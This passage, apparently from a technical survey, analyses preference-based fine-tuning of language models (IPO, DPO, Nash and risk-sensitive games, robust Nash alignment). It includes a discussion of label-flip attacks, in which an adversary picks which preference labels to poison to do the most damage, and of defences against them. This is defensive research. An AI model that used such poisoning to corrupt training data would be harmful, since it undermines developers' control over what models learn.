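Real labelling errors are rarely uniform. *RE-PO* lists inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, low effort and deliberate sabotage among the causes. When the flip rate varies between pairs, the margins shrink by different factors and the order can change.

In the three-response example, suppose raters make mistakes only when comparing A with B. Reversing 20% of those labels lowers A's win rate over B from 0.90 to 0.74. With equal data on each pair, A's average win rate falls from 0.57 to 0.51, below C's 0.53, so IPO now ranks C first. IPO switches from A to C once the error rate on this pair passes 12.5%, and DPO switches at the same point because it ranks by the same averages.

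Uneven noise also moves the Nash policy, from (0.14, 0.29, 0.57) to (0.19, 0.37, 0.44). Under the true preferences, always answering A beats the new policy 55.9% of the time. The new policy stays inside the true Smith set if there are no ties and each pair's flip rate is below one half, because the noise then doesn't reverse any majority preference.

An attacker can choose the flips that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) measures, before training, how much damage flipping each comparison's label could do. A flip adds a term proportional to h to the DPO loss. If log-probabilities are linear in fixed features of the responses, the flip changes the gradient by τ times the difference between the two responses' features, whichever label the dataset records. The paper's simplest defence removes the K comparisons with the largest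 differences, which also discards some clean data.

The squared loss gives no extra protection against flipped labels. Flipping a label changes the loss from (h − c)² to (h + c)², where c = 1/(2τ), which adds 4ch. This term is again proportional to h, so flipping a label still does the most harm in comparisons where h is largest.

### Overshooting the target

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's loss rises again once h passes its target. At τ = 0.1, a preferred pair with h = 10 has the same loss as one with h = 0. This can make IPO worse at handling a wrong label. Suppose h has reached 10 in the correct direction and the next label is flipped. IPO's gradient is then three times as strong as it would be at h = 0, while DPO's is 1.5 times as strong and can never be more than twice as strong.

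Overshooting also explains why extra evidence can weaken what IPO has learned. Suppose the data contain one label for A over B and one for B over C. IPO can fit both exactly, with A at 5 above B and B at 5 above C, which puts A at 10 above C. Now add a label for A over C, which agrees with everything the policy has learned. Its target is also 5, so the policy has overshot, and the least-squares fit must minimise

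(u − 5)² + (v − 5)² + (u + v − 5)²,

where u and v are the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The minimum is at u = v = 3.33. The new comparison has drawn all three scores together, and the policy prefers A to B less than before.

This result is correct by IPO's standard. With all three pairs present, the gaps match the differences in average win rate against an even mix, which are both 1/3 before division by τ. The earlier fit was misleading because it put A further above C than any preference probability could justify. But the strength of a preference for A over B still depends on whether the data include C.

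DPO doesn't have this problem when preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C equally often, so that A beats C 98.8% of the time. DPO fits the same scores whether or not the data include the comparison of A with C. With IPO at τ = 0.1, including that comparison shrinks the gap between A and B, and the gap between B and C, from 4.0 to 3.0.

Tang and colleagues list a truncated squared loss among the alternatives, which is zero once h passes the target. With this loss, the added comparison would leave the gaps at 5. But larger gaps would give the same loss, so the minimiser is no longer unique. In their experiments, the squared, logistic and other losses achieved similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference once τ was tuned for each.

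A change in the gaps is less serious than a change in the order. With independent pairs, IPO's order doesn't depend on μ if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Under that condition, a response that beats another does at least as well against every third response, so it has the higher average win rate for any μ. The test where skewed data misled IPO and DPO but not SRPO used preferences that contain no cycle but violate this condition.

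Fisch and colleagues keep the squared loss but replace its target. They first train a reward model r on the comparisons, then minimise

E[ ( r(y) − r(y′) − τ h(y, y′) )² ].

The reward model supplies a target for any pair of responses, including pairs that no rater compared. Fisch and colleagues report that training on these targets matches DPO and IPO on unbiased data and clearly beats both on biased data. This advantage doesn't carry over to cyclic preferences, because the targets come from a single score for each response, and such scores can't represent a cycle.

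A policy can also fit the target exactly and still give the rejected response the higher probability. At τ = 0.1, IPO's target for a single label is to multiply the odds of the preferred response by 148, so if the reference made the rejected response 1,000 times as likely, it remains more likely. Gaps this large arise easily in long text. Two 200-token responses whose average log-probabilities differ by 0.035 per token differ in probability by a factor of about 1,100. Random flips make this worse by lowering the average target, which corresponds to a factor of only 20 when 20% of labels are flipped. Ranking accuracy, the share of recorded pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, can therefore be low because of the KL penalty rather than a failure to learn.

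### A pessimistic average over opponents

The preference game scores a response by its average win rate, which hides how much its results vary. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, replace the average with a risk measure R, which gives bad outcomes extra weight. Their fixed point is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( R[ P(y beats Y′) ] / τ ), with Y′ drawn from π.

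One choice is entropic risk, −(1/k) log E[ e^(−kX) ], which is close to the average when k is small and to the worst outcome when k is large. In the three-response example, all responses average one half against the Nash policy, but A's results range from 0.3 to 0.9 and C's only from 0.4 to 0.7. With k = 5, τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the fixed point for (A, B, C) is (0.17, 0.19, 0.64), compared with (0.28, 0.20, 0.52) without the adjustment. Always answering C wins 51.6% of the time against the adjusted policy, down from 53.6% against the unadjusted one. The improvement is partly luck, because the adjustment favors C and the KL penalty had been keeping C's probability too low.

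One policy can still play both sides, even though the two players' payoffs no longer sum to a constant. The opponent's payoff for answering y is −P(Y′ beats y), which equals P(y beats Y′) − 1. Adding a constant to every outcome changes the risk measure R by that constant, and constants cancel when the probabilities are normalised, so both players solve the same equation. The paper's printed definition of a risk measure also states that better outcomes get lower values, which contradicts the rule about constants, but the argument for a single policy needs only that rule.

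Convergence becomes harder with a risk measure. The earlier uniqueness proof relied on win rates cancelling exactly, which requires ordinary averages. Horwitz and colleagues instead require λ ≤ τ/2, where λ measures how far the risk measure disturbs that cancellation and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. Risk measures that disturb the cancellation more therefore need a stronger penalty. When λ < τ/2, the error of an extragradient method shrinks in proportion to (1 − η(τ − 2λ))^T.

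The method also needs more comparisons. IPO can replace two average win rates with one label because averages are linear, but a risk measure isn't. With one sampled opponent, the entropic estimate equals that opponent's result, so it averages to the ordinary win rate and the pessimism disappears. With m opponents, the estimate has a bias of order 1/m, which further training doesn't remove.

Horwitz and colleagues reduce this bias by keeping a running estimate of it and subtracting the estimate from the gradient. They describe the estimate as a second player, but it is a vector rather than another policy, and it is computed from samples already drawn. In a small numerical game with m = 15, this method lowered the final squared error by a factor of about 50. For language models, they report better safety results with no statistically significant loss in preference win rate.

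The same approach can apply pessimism across groups of raters, penalising responses that one group likes and another strongly dislikes. Pessimism across prompts or pairs changes which errors training concentrates on, but leaves the solution for each prompt the same.

### An adversary that chooses the preferences

Risk-sensitive games still assume that P is correct. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, allow for errors in P itself. An adversary can replace the estimated probabilities p* with any others, p, whose total divergence from them is at most ρ:

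D(p ‖ p*) = Σ over pairs [ p log( p/p* ) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − p*) ) ] ≤ ρ.

The learner maximises its regularised win rate against the worst combination of opponent and preferences. If ρ is large enough to include the true preferences, this worst-case value is a lower bound on the learner's regularised payoff.

To reduce a margin of m to zero, the adversary must use −½ log(1 − 4m²) of its budget. In the three-response example, this is 0.020 for B over C, 0.087 for C over A and 0.51 for A over B. A budget of 0.1 can therefore erase either of the two smaller margins, but not both.

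The closed-form best response doesn't make this problem easy. Substituting it for the opponent leaves a concave function of p to minimise, and minimising concave functions over a set like this is NP-hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues therefore turn the limit into a price, using a Lagrange multiplier γ:

F = P_p(π beats π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) + γ( D(p ‖ p*) − ρ ).

This proxy game has four players:

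| Player | Chooses | Effect on F |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | its policy π | raises it |
| Multiplier | the price γ, between γ_min and γ_max | raises it |
| Opponent | its policy π′ | lowers it |
| Preference adversary | the probabilities p | lowers it |

In the original problem, γ depends on the opponent's choice, whereas the proxy sets γ first. The proxy's value is therefore never higher than the original's, so a guarantee for the proxy also holds for the original. If τγ_min ≥ 1/4, the two values differ by at most ργ_min, apart from a small error δ that comes from keeping the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

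This bound is often too loose to be useful. The requirement on γ_min means that ργ_min is at least ρ/(4τ). At τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, the values Ahmed and colleagues used in their tests on small games, ρ/(4τ) is 1, which is the whole range of a win rate.

Their exactness condition, which would remove the gap, can never hold as stated. It requires the best γ to lie between γ_min and γ_max for every pair of policies, and γ_min is positive. But when both players use the same policy, the win rate is one half whatever the preferences, and the best γ is zero. A weaker version might require the bounds to hold only at the solution. Even then, the best γ is at most 1/√(8ρ), so the condition needs ρ ≤ 2τ². At τ = 0.05, that means ρ can be at most 0.005.

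Ahmed and colleagues solve the proxy with optimistic mirror descent. For a fixed δ, the duality gap of the average iterate falls as 1/T, but the constant grows as 1/δ. Setting δ proportional to 1/√T balances the two errors, and the average policy then comes within order 1/√T + ργ_min of the best worst-case value. Under the exactness condition, only the 1/√T term would remain. As with ordinary self-play, the guarantee covers only the average policy.

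The tests on small games used 60 three-response cycles, each with one narrow margin. When training and evaluation used the same budget, the robust policy had a better worst-case value than the ordinary Nash policy on all 60. But the policy trained with a budget of ρ = 0.4 did worse on average than the Nash policy when the adversary's budget was only 0.05 or 0.10. Although the paper describes the wider margins, between 0.25 and 0.40, as too large to reverse, the formula above implies that a budget of 0.4 can erase any margin up to 0.37.

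Ahmed and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen language model to summarise Reddit posts. PairRM supplied the estimated preferences, which were cyclic in 1.4% of triples. Three other models judged the summaries from each of two training budgets, giving six comparisons. The robust policy beat Nash-MD-PG in five, with win rates from 57.7% to 73.2%, and tied in the other. The two methods also used different opponents, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the preference adversary.

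In that experiment, the opponent was a second trained policy. Self-play can't replace it, because p affects the payoff only through the terms π(y)π′(y′) − π(y′)π′(y). When π′ is a copy of π, these terms are all zero, so the adversary can't affect the payoff through p.

To train one policy, a developer can restrict the adversary to a short list of preference models, such as one per group of raters. PROSPER's construction then applies, with preference models in place of criteria. As with criteria, the worst mixture of the listed models is a single model, so with three groups of raters, checking each group's model covers every weighting of them.
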